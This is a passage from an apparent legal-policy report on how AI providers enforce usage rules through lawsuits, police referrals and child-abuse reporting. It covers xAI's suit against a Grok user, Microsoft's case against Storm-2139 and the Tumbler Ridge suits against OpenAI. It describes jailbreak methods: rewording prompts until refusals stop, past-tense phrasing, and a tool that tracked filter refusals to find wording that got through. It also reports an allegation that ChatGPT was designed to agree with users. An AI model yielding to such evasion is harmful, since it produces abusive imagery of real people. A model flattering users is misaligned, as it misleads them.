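xAI has since failed to clear it. Devin Rose sued the company over automatic renewals of a $30-a-month Grok subscription, and xAI asked the court to send the case to arbitration, as its terms required. On 22 October 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused because the notice on Grok's sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). In a privacy suit, a California federal judge also found that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave users adequate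 notice of the terms, Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported.

Users brought both cases, but the reasoning would also help a user whom the company sued, because someone who never agreed to the terms cannot have breached them. The rulings do not settle the matter even for Musk's companies. In another suit, the company argued that three judges in the district had already enforced X's clause sending disputes to Texas, according to KQED.

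That suit also raised the question of whether revised terms bind existing users. One plaintiff had opened an account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions. KQED's legal expert said courts are inconsistent on this point. A user who signed up in 2023 might therefore argue that they never accepted a prohibition added in 2026.

Providers can easily remove doubt about whether users agreed to their terms by making them tick a box at sign-up and again after each important change. Agreement is easier to prove with businesses, which often sign an order form or negotiate the contract. Such doubts therefore protect some individual subscribers but would do little for a company using the API.

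### When copyright law overrides the contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, which federal law can override, or "preempt." The Copyright Act preempts state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI providers are vulnerable to this rule because they probably own no copyright in what their models write. Many providers also tell customers that the customers own it. A provider that used its contract to control copying of that text would be claiming a right that Congress did not give it.

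Courts disagree about when the Copyright Act overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Act does not override a simple contract between two parties, because such a contract is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed that decision. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York took a different view and rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions against its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its claim amounted to an attempt to control copying.

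In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California case about scraping, Judge William Alsup concluded that X's terms would create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress had enacted. He distinguished the terms X imposed on hundreds of millions of users from contracts that two sophisticated companies negotiate.

A ban on using outputs to train a competing model is the term most vulnerable to these arguments. As in the Genius case, the provider would be trying to stop others from copying text it does not own. A judge may also notice that AI companies defend their own copying of the web as fair use, the copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses. The ban also carries antitrust risk, because courts are more suspicious of a company that sells only to customers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to sell.

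Even an enforceable ban binds only the people who agreed to it. SenseTime bought other people's exchanges with Claude, so it did not need an account to get them. Anthropic might have a claim against the sellers, but they may be small businesses with little money.

Rules against misuse have a better chance of being enforced. A rule against impersonating real people protects their privacy and a rule against ransomware protects the public, but neither gives the provider control over copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign who had used ChatGPT to answer real people's posts. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the campaign's harm to the company, not to any copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts would often have good policy reasons to enforce such rules, but warn that Judge Alsup's approach could threaten some of them if other courts adopted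 it.

The wording of a misuse rule can weaken it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that it would collect money from them if they knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money. A claim under that rule would be about copying, so it could fail in the same way Genius's did.

The preemption argument seems weakest for the customers this report mainly covers. Larkfield would have to argue that copyright law prevents a provider from enforcing a promise not to commit fraud, and few judges would be receptive. Courts also treat a promise to pay as a reason not to find a contract preempted, and API customers pay for a service as well as for text. Preemption is a more serious obstacle to claims over distillation, especially in New York and perhaps California.

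A term can also influence people when no court would enforce it. Newman and Sawicki cite research that legally void clauses can still intimidate people, and many users will not know whether a rule would survive a challenge. A company can also usually close an account without a court's help, even if the term the user broke is unenforceable.

The law described above is American, and European courts have reached nearly the opposite result on a similar question. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered Ryanair's attempt to stop a price-comparison website from using its flight data. It held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protects a database, EU database law does not prevent the owner from restricting its use by contract. A provider might therefore find it easier to enforce a ban on distillation in Europe, if the defendant had accepted the terms.

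### Hacking laws and technical barriers

Providers can also sue under statutes that do not depend on a contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes unauthorised access to computers and lets victims claim damages. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not exceed authorised access under the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who uses a paid account to write scam letters therefore breaks the contract but does not exceed authorised access.

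Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to jailbreaks. Someone who asks for a password-cracking program "for a class" has talked the model into helping but has not broken into a computer. Some scholars suggest that getting past a model's trained refusals could count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch.

A banned user who comes back is easier to pursue. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. The Supreme Court's later decision did not involve a user whose permission had been withdrawn. A provider could therefore argue that the first ban ended Larkfield's authorisation and that using any later account, opened under a false name, was unlawful access. The argument would be strongest if the provider had told Larkfield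 explicitly that the ban covered its people as well as the account.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley doubted that a model's safeguards qualify, because they do not guard a copyrighted work and users can get past them by accident, for example by putting a question in the past tense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office also took the view that bypassing a model's safeguards is not circumvention under the Act.

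The table compares how these claims would work against two kinds of defendant.

| Claim | Customer who breaks the usage policy | Outsider who uses a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Available if the customer accepted the terms and the provider can prove a loss | Usually unavailable, because the outsider used somebody else's contract |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak while the account is open, stronger after a ban | Strong |
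| DMCA | Weak | Arguable, because the key controls access to the provider's software |

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. They had used customers' stolen credentials to reach OpenAI's models on Azure. Some of them built a program for sending image requests and a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft, and they sold access to others. Users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The program was built to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts, and it reported when the filters had refused one, so users could learn which wording got past the filters.

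Microsoft made seven claims, none for breach of contract. Two were under the DMCA, one was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and one was under racketeering law, which allows triple damages. Two more were for interfering with Microsoft's customers' contracts and trespassing on its computers. The seventh was under trademark law. Microsoft's service had embedded a label in each image naming Microsoft as the source, so the group was distributing harmful images with Microsoft's name in them.

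Microsoft sued three defendants who do not appear to have made any images that broke its rules, because its case rested on how the defendants gained access. Relying on access also let Microsoft avoid most of Henderson and Lemley's objections. For the DMCA claims, it argued that API keys control access to its own copyrighted software, so it does not matter who owns the images. The DMCA also provides the fixed sums that providers' contracts lack. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two claims.

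Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could judge people in Iran or Vietnam. Its argument relied partly on a relay computer in the state and on the group's use of web addresses ending in .org and .net, which companies based in Reston, Virginia, administer. The web addresses also mattered in practice, because a court with power over those companies can order them to hand over an address wherever its owner lives.

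Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how a temporary restraining order and an injunction let the company seize a website central to the group's operation. When the court made the filings public in January 2025, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details.

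The first filing also helped Microsoft learn more about the group. In February 2025 the company named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its claims against one of those two for the time being. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

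Microsoft does not seem to have sued mainly for the defendants' money, and it may never collect any. Microsoft's later account, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions the seizure of the group's web addresses but no judgment, payment or arrest. It does report punishments in other cases, including prison sentences in Egypt for members of a group that sold phishing kits.

If the four never respond, the case could end like Microsoft's 2019 suit against a North Korean hacking group. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a permanent injunction and a default judgment, which a court can give when defendants do not answer. Such an order helps Microsoft keep control of web addresses but does not make anyone in North Korea pay.

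Microsoft had stopped much of the abuse before it went to court. It cancelled and replaced the stolen keys in September 2024, three months before it sued, and believed the group would otherwise have kept using them. The lawsuit then allowed Microsoft to carry out the seizure and name people in the group. The reaction in the group's chat channels is some evidence that this frightened people, but it does not show that any of them gave up.

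### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

The clearest attempt to enforce a usage policy in court is xAI's July 2026 lawsuit against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the complaint, filed in federal court in Texas. xAI alleged that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' consent. It also alleged that Grok refused at first and that Harwood kept changing his prompts to get around the refusals.

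xAI accused him of breaching its terms and acceptable use policy. It asked for unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from its service. xAI could ban Harwood without a court, but an order would carry a heavier threat, because someone who defies a court order can be fined or jailed for contempt.

Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company also relied on its indemnity clause, which would require Harwood to cover xAI's costs if the people in the images sued it. Techdirt found no sign that any of them had sued, so xAI may not yet have a loss to recover under the clause.

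The clause may also be narrower than it looks. If Texas law governs it, xAI cannot make Harwood pay for its own negligence unless the contract specifically provides for that. The text Techdirt quotes covers claims related to a user's conduct but does not mention xAI's negligence. A victim's strongest claim against xAI would probably be that it released an image tool without adequate safeguards, a claim Harwood might not have to cover. Harwood could also use the California rulings about Grok's sign-up page to argue that he never accepted the terms, although a Texas judge would not have to follow them.

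xAI sued Harwood while it was defending itself against people who blamed the company for similar images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A class action filed that January alleged that xAI knew the danger and failed to build safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). A California judge has since refused to pause a class action over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. The company also faced a claim in London by the MP Jess Asato, a consumer-protection suit by the city of Baltimore and a criminal investigation in Paris.

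The Harwood complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), supports xAI's side of those disputes by presenting Grok as a "neutral tool" that a determined man abused. But it could also help the people suing xAI. If Harwood got what he wanted by rewording his requests, they can ask why such a simple method worked.

News reports called this the first case of its kind, or one of the first. xAI had already sued a user for breach of contract in January 2026, but not for misuse. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in Texas for breaking the clause that requires users to bring their disputes there. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms did not apply because her claim concerned images made without her consent, not her own use of the service. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al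 v. St Clair* (2026) reported that she had asked the court to dismiss the suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying". The case shows how companies can use broad terms against victims who have an account.

Harwood had not publicly responded when the first reports appeared, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. Courts often pause a civil suit while the defendant faces criminal charges over the same conduct, so a decision on whether xAI's terms are enforceable could take a long time.

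### Why providers seldom sue

xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 by the time it sued Harwood. If it sued one user for every 52,222 accounts it suspended, and won $1 million each time, the threat would add about $19 to a violator's expected cost. That is roughly the price of a new account, so the suit could deter many people only if xAI brought far more of them.

Most violators would be poor targets for a lawsuit. Scammers usually sign up under false names, and many live in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Even a defendant the provider can find may owe very little. Larkfield had spent $2,000, the most it could owe under a cap like Anthropic's, while a contested lawsuit could easily cost $100,000. At that cost, the provider would lose at least $98,000 even if it won, unless the court also made Larkfield pay the provider's legal fees.

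Henderson and Lemley thought uncertain law, more than cost, kept some of the world's largest companies from suing to enforce their terms. A provider that lost a test case would weaken its terms against every customer, whereas an untested clause can still discourage violations. AI companies also have a particular reason to avoid cases about copying, because a win could help publishers enforce terms against them. The opposite ruling, that copyright law overrides terms of use, would help AI companies defend their own scraping of other websites.

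No provider appears to have sued over distillation, although Anthropic has made detailed public accusations. This may be because Anthropic would have to persuade a court that its ban on competing models is enforceable, then collect the judgment from a company in China.

A lawsuit also exposes the provider's records. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, Harwood could ask how often Grok's filters failed and what xAI's staff knew about it. The people suing xAI would want to read the answers. Suing also draws attention to the harm. Techdirt's headline about the Harwood case mentioned the lawsuits against xAI before it mentioned the user.

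Because arbitration is usually private, a provider could have recovered fees or damages from a business customer without the public knowing. A case that other customers never heard about would do little to deter them.

Lawsuits make the most sense against people who resell access to many users. Resellers may have revenue to recover and websites to seize, and one court order can disrupt hundreds of users. The sender of an email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay server connected with Storm-2139 had more than 3,500 users. A provider that wanted lawsuits to discourage misuse could start by suing resellers within reach of American or European courts.

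## Reports to the police and child-protection bodies

A provider that thinks a lawsuit isn't worth the cost can still tell the police what it knows. Police investigate at public expense, and they can reach the person behind the account. User data gets to the state in three ways:

- Mandatory reports. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and EU law requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life.
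- Referrals. The provider decides for itself to tell the police about a user.
- Compelled disclosure. A subpoena, court order or warrant obliges the provider to hand over data.

### The duty to report child abuse material

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The duty covers photographs, videos and computer-generated images that look like a real child, but not written stories. Since 2024 it has also covered sex trafficking and online enticement of children. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

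The statute does not require anyone to look for the material. A provider that never scans uploads breaks no law and will find little to report, so the report totals depend partly on how hard each company looks.

| Reports to NCMEC | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 |
| xAI, according to its lawsuit against a Grok user | 2026, up to July | 73,604 |
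| xAI, according to its letter to a senator | 2025 | Over 135,000 |
| xAI, according to the same letter | 2026, up to the letter's date | Over 127,000 |

OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and it counts later additions to a serious case separately, so its total is not a count of users or images. At Anthropic, 84% of reports came from hash matching, so most concerned known images that users had uploaded rather than anything Claude had made. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. OpenAI filed eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but it also has many more users, and its models make images.

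xAI's own figures conflict. xAI (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had already filed over 127,000 reports this year, in reply to a letter he had sent in April. Yet Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM* quotes the lower figure of 73,604 from the July complaint. The complaint may count only reports about images that users generated, but that is a guess.

Industry-wide counts are also hard to interpret. NCMEC received more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Many of these reports do not establish what part AI played.

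Police also need enough detail to act on a report. Grassley (2026) wrote to Elon Musk that some companies had not given NCMEC and the police sufficient data to prosecute suspects. A verified name helps police far more than a disposable email address.

### When a company's search becomes a police search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so prosecutors can normally use what a provider finds when it scans uploads for its own reasons. They may lose that evidence if the provider was acting for the government. Courts ask whether officials required or encouraged the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. They have generally accepted that companies have their own reasons to keep child abuse images off their services. A law that forced providers to scan could help defendants, who would argue that every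 scan was a warrantless government search.

NCMEC is a private non-profit, but a federal appeals court in Denver treated it as part of the government in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four, and the court held that this was a new search because it went further than AOL's search.

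Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open reported files that nobody at the company has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court in California required one for images that Google had reported after an automated match. Appeals courts in New Orleans and Cincinnati have allowed police to open such files without a warrant, because a hash match makes the content almost certain. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching, so police would have a stronger case for opening the images in Anthropic's 2,018 classifier reports without a warrant if an employee had viewed each one first.

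The same problem could arise with conversations about violence if providers worked too closely with police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised the Canadian government direct contacts with its police and joint work on the criteria for referrals. If OpenAI had a similar arrangement with American police, a defendant could argue that it was reading chats on behalf of the police. That argument would probably fail, because OpenAI already monitored chats to enforce its own rules, but it would be stronger if officials began choosing what OpenAI looked for.

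### What the police can demand

Investigators who already have a suspect can use legal process to request data from the provider. OpenAI (2026) requires at least a subpoena before it gives American authorities non-content data, such as a name, email address or payment record. For prompts and outputs, it requires a warrant or equivalent. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without either.

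| Type of request to OpenAI | Received July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's transparency page. Non-content requests almost tripled in half a year, though from a low base. The emergency figures count requests from police, not OpenAI's own referrals. OpenAI received ten of these requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to only one, according to its report for that period. The table leaves out national security requests, which US law lets companies publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

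A detective investigating Larkfield would have to identify the account unambiguously in any request to OpenAI, so a victim's letter would not be enough without something like a payment record. The detective would also need to act quickly, because OpenAI normally keeps API prompts for no more than 30 days. A preservation request makes OpenAI keep the existing data for 90 days and can be extended once by another 90, which leaves time to get a warrant. Like Anthropic, OpenAI normally notifies the user unless the law forbids it, but it may withhold notice in exceptional cases such as an emergency.

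Foreign police often face a slower procedure. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company, which requires an order under Irish law or a request through government channels, although it sometimes accepts foreign orders directly. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, is meant to speed this up by letting authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider in another. It isn't clear that the regulation covers chatbots.

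### Laws written for email

The American rules on reporting, referral and compelled disclosure all depend on definitions in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act covers "electronic communication services", which let people send messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. The second definition fits a chatbot better, because a chatbot does not carry a message to another person.

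The Stored Communications Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't allowed to use it for anything except storage and processing. A provider that reads chats to enforce its rules, or trains models on them, may have gone beyond that. If so, the Act would neither stop it from giving a conversation to the police nor require the police to get a warrant. Users would have to rely on the provider's contract, privacy law and the Constitution. The constitutional protection is uncertain because prosecutors can argue that people give up their privacy when they share information with a company. The Supreme Court limited that argument in 2018, when it required a warrant for long-term phone location records.

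Courts have not yet settled these questions for chatbots. So far, providers have acted as if the laws apply. OpenAI asks for warrants, and xAI told Grassley it was committed to its obligations under section 2258A.

### Reporting threats to life

The Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a provider to disclose a conversation to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury makes disclosure necessary. Larkfield's letters would not qualify, because losing money is not a physical danger. To refer Larkfield to the authorities, a provider would have to rely on another exception, such as the consent customers gave when they accepted its terms.

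In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This applies even if the crime is only likely to happen and is not imminent. It is unsettled whether the requirement covers private chats, as it is for the Act's rules on account closures, but OpenAI would find it hard to claim that ChatGPT falls outside a law it already reports under.

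OpenAI's test for a referral is whether a conversation shows an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It does not define "imminent" or "credible", but a conversation can meet the test even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. In the few cases that OpenAI investigates in depth, it assesses the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the hard ones.

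OpenAI's test for referring cases to the police has become looser over the past year. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm, as Noor Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. Its April 2026 statement reads as a commitment to notify the police. O'Leary also wrote that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. OpenAI banned that account in 2025 but did not tell the police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning.

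OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. With hundreds of millions of users, that is about one referral per million users or fewer. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether the looser test produced more referrals, or how many of the 200 led to anything.

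Anthropic publishes no comparable test for when it will share data with the police. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with them when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. This is broader than OpenAI's test, since the harm need not be imminent and can be to property alone. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objected that outsiders cannot see who makes the decision, how quickly, or what happens to the conversations that are not reported. Anthropic also publishes no count of police referrals.

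### The people Anthropic reported

The best evidence of Anthropic's practice comes from police and court records, which the San Francisco Standard reviewed and Focal News summarised in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to the city's police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or Anthropic's customer support service, and in all five cases the company gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses.

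The table shows three of those five cases and two that reached police elsewhere.

| Case | What the user wrote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, June | Would come to Anthropic's office with a pistol, after failing to get a refund | The user kept the account and still uses Claude |
| San Francisco, July | Would bring 20 pounds of explosive to Anthropic's headquarters | Unclear whether the police arrested anyone |
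| San Francisco, August | Had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei in his sights | Anthropic banned the account; police had not arrested him by 4 September |
| Florida, September | Would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun | Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge |
| South Korea, November | Would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police found no explosives and closed the case at his home |

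Anthropic reported some threats that its own staff doubted. The analyst who told police about the July message did not think it credible, because the offices were closed that week and no attack had followed. The employee who reported the Oklahoma man did think that threat was credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The employee had run a background check and found a criminal history involving violence. Oddly, the Oklahoma man kept his account, while the man who said he was joking about the rifle lost his. The Oklahoma man told the Standard that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

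A provider that does not believe a threat cannot easily rely on the law's emergency exception, which requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger. Anthropic may instead have relied on its terms or on the exception for protecting its own property.

The American Prospect, a magazine critical of the company, reported that Anthropic had cited internal policy in refusing to show San Francisco police the user's messages. This gives the user some privacy, but officers then have only a name and someone else's description of a threat. They can't judge for themselves whether the user was joking, and may have to visit them to find out.

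The Florida case went furthest. According to the arrest report cited in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), the woman wrote about the Lee County Sheriff's Office on 26 September and about the gun the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them because they were so severe, and the company informed law enforcement. By 30 September she faced a charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings, a second-degree felony that can bring up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for 2 November.

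She told investigators that she used AI like a diary, which could be her defence. The Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. Prosecutors can answer that Anthropic's staff could and did read the chat. But the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that the state must also show that a defendant at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. That is harder to prove if she believed nobody would read them.

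In the Korean case, the man wrote his message on 24 November because he was angry at one of Claude's answers, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026). Anthropic sent the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026) reported that officers went to check whether he owned explosives or other hazardous materials, while a special police unit stood by. He said he had been swearing as a joke.

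The officers reached him eight days after the message. In the August case, Anthropic contacted police on a Tuesday morning about a threat made the previous Friday afternoon. Both responses would have been too slow to stop a same-day attack.

Four of the five users in the table threatened Anthropic itself. The San Francisco records covered only threats against the company's own staff, and threats against other people would reach police elsewhere, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic mainly reports threats against its staff.

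### Deterrence and its costs

A police report can have consequences that a new account won't undo, so it should deter people more than a ban does. According to the July complaint, xAI's figures for child abuse material in 2026 were at least 244 arrests and 52,222 suspended accounts, or roughly one arrest for every 214 suspensions. That rate is close to the 0.5% chance of punishment that added $1,000 to a fraudster's expected cost in the earlier example. Prison sentences for child abuse images can run to many years. The ratio is imprecise because one person can hold several accounts, an arrest is not a conviction, and police may still be working on many of the reports.

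Users who threaten violence seem less likely to weigh the risk of arrest. The man in Oklahoma was angry about a refund, and others said they were joking. Publicity might make such users more careful about what they type, without making anyone less dangerous. The one person in 50 who means the threat could switch to another company's chatbot or say nothing.

The benefit of referrals depends mostly on how many of the referred users would have attacked someone, which nobody has measured. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If 1 in 50 of those users would have carried out an attack and police stopped half of them, referrals would prevent eight attacks a year, and few people would object to the 784 reports about users who would not have attacked anyone. If only 1 in 2,000 would have attacked and police again stopped half, referrals would prevent one attack every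 five years, and about 4,000 people would have to explain themselves to the police.

Some of those police visits will be dangerous. In the United States, officers who expect an armed suspect may arrive with guns drawn, and the person who opens the door may be in a mental health crisis. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings recorded signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. Visits can also do more ordinary harm, as when neighbours notice a police unit outside a flat in Namyangju, and someone can lose a job over an arrest even if prosecutors later drop the charge.

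The prospect of a police visit may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts at all. No one has measured this well for chatbots, but a similar effect has occurred elsewhere online. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence, though the readers had done nothing illegal. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, the woman in Florida apparently did not know that employees could read her chats. Now that her case has been in the news, some people with similar thoughts will not tell Claude, which then cannot calm them down or suggest where to get help.

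OpenAI tries to limit this by treating suicide differently. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company gives users who mention suicide a helpline number and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police. This distinction is harder to apply to someone who writes about killing both himself and his wife, and a frightened user may not know about it.

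Providers can also respond without involving the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that it could pause an account after repeated cases. These measures suit an angry user with no plan but would do little to stop someone who already has a gun.

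OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027. The most useful figures it could include are how many referrals led police to find a weapon or bring a charge, how many ended after a visit with no further action, and how long each took to reach an officer. OpenAI would have to get this information from the police, who have no general duty to share it.

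## Liability for not warning the police

A provider that reads a threatening conversation and decides not to call the police may have to defend that decision in court. OpenAI is now defending such a decision over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in a case that began with an account ban.

### From the ban to the lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who, according to press reports, had described scenes of gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it for breaking the usage policy. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police, according to the AP report *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (Fortune, 2026). It decided not to because it had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its rules then required for a referral.

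On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that the user had a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave the details to the police. On 26 February O'Leary told Canada's AI minister that under its newer, more flexible criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it found it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

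OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, the human review, the decision not to refer the case to the police, and the second account. It is still only alleged that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, and that the company's leaders refused.

The parents of a wounded girl sued in March. On 29 April, seven families filed suits against OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. People who had been at the school filed thirty more on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September, and by mid-November OpenAI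 faced 41 suits in the San Francisco court.

The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, but its complaint gives no total. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that before the province sued tobacco and opioid companies, it passed statutes that let it recover such costs. It has no such statute for this case. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services, which may be why the complaint repeatedly calls these costs extraordinary.

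### What the plaintiffs must prove

The province makes eight claims under California law, and the families make the same eight and add three more. Most of the dispute concerns these four:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers saw a credible risk, and OpenAI's leaders chose not to report it | OpenAI had a legal duty to warn, and a warning would probably have prevented the deaths |
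| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse | A chatbot is the kind of dangerous thing the rule covers, and OpenAI knew or should have known who was using it |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly | The carelessness increased the danger, or the police or public relied on OpenAI |
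| Design defect | OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold users' attention and agree with them, without reliable refusals | A safer design was feasible and would have made a difference |

Each claim also requires a causal link to the deaths, and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. To win on the failure to warn, the plaintiffs must show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. Officers might have seized weapons or arranged psychiatric care, or they might have visited, been told that it was all fiction, and left.

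Negligent entrustment usually concerns things like cars, where someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend may have to pay for the damage if the friend crashes. The nearest equivalent here is the second account, but OpenAI says it did not know whose it was until after the shooting. The plaintiffs would therefore have to argue that a competent system for recognising banned users would have detected the account.

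A bystander generally has no duty to rescue a swimmer, but under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, one who starts a rescue must take reasonable care. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took on a similar duty when it told the public that it looked for threats and referred serious ones to the police. They would find it hard to show that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on this, since few people there can have known how OpenAI screened its users.

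The families and the province also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, a claim that requires proof of much more than carelessness. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim under a federal terrorism statute in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters.

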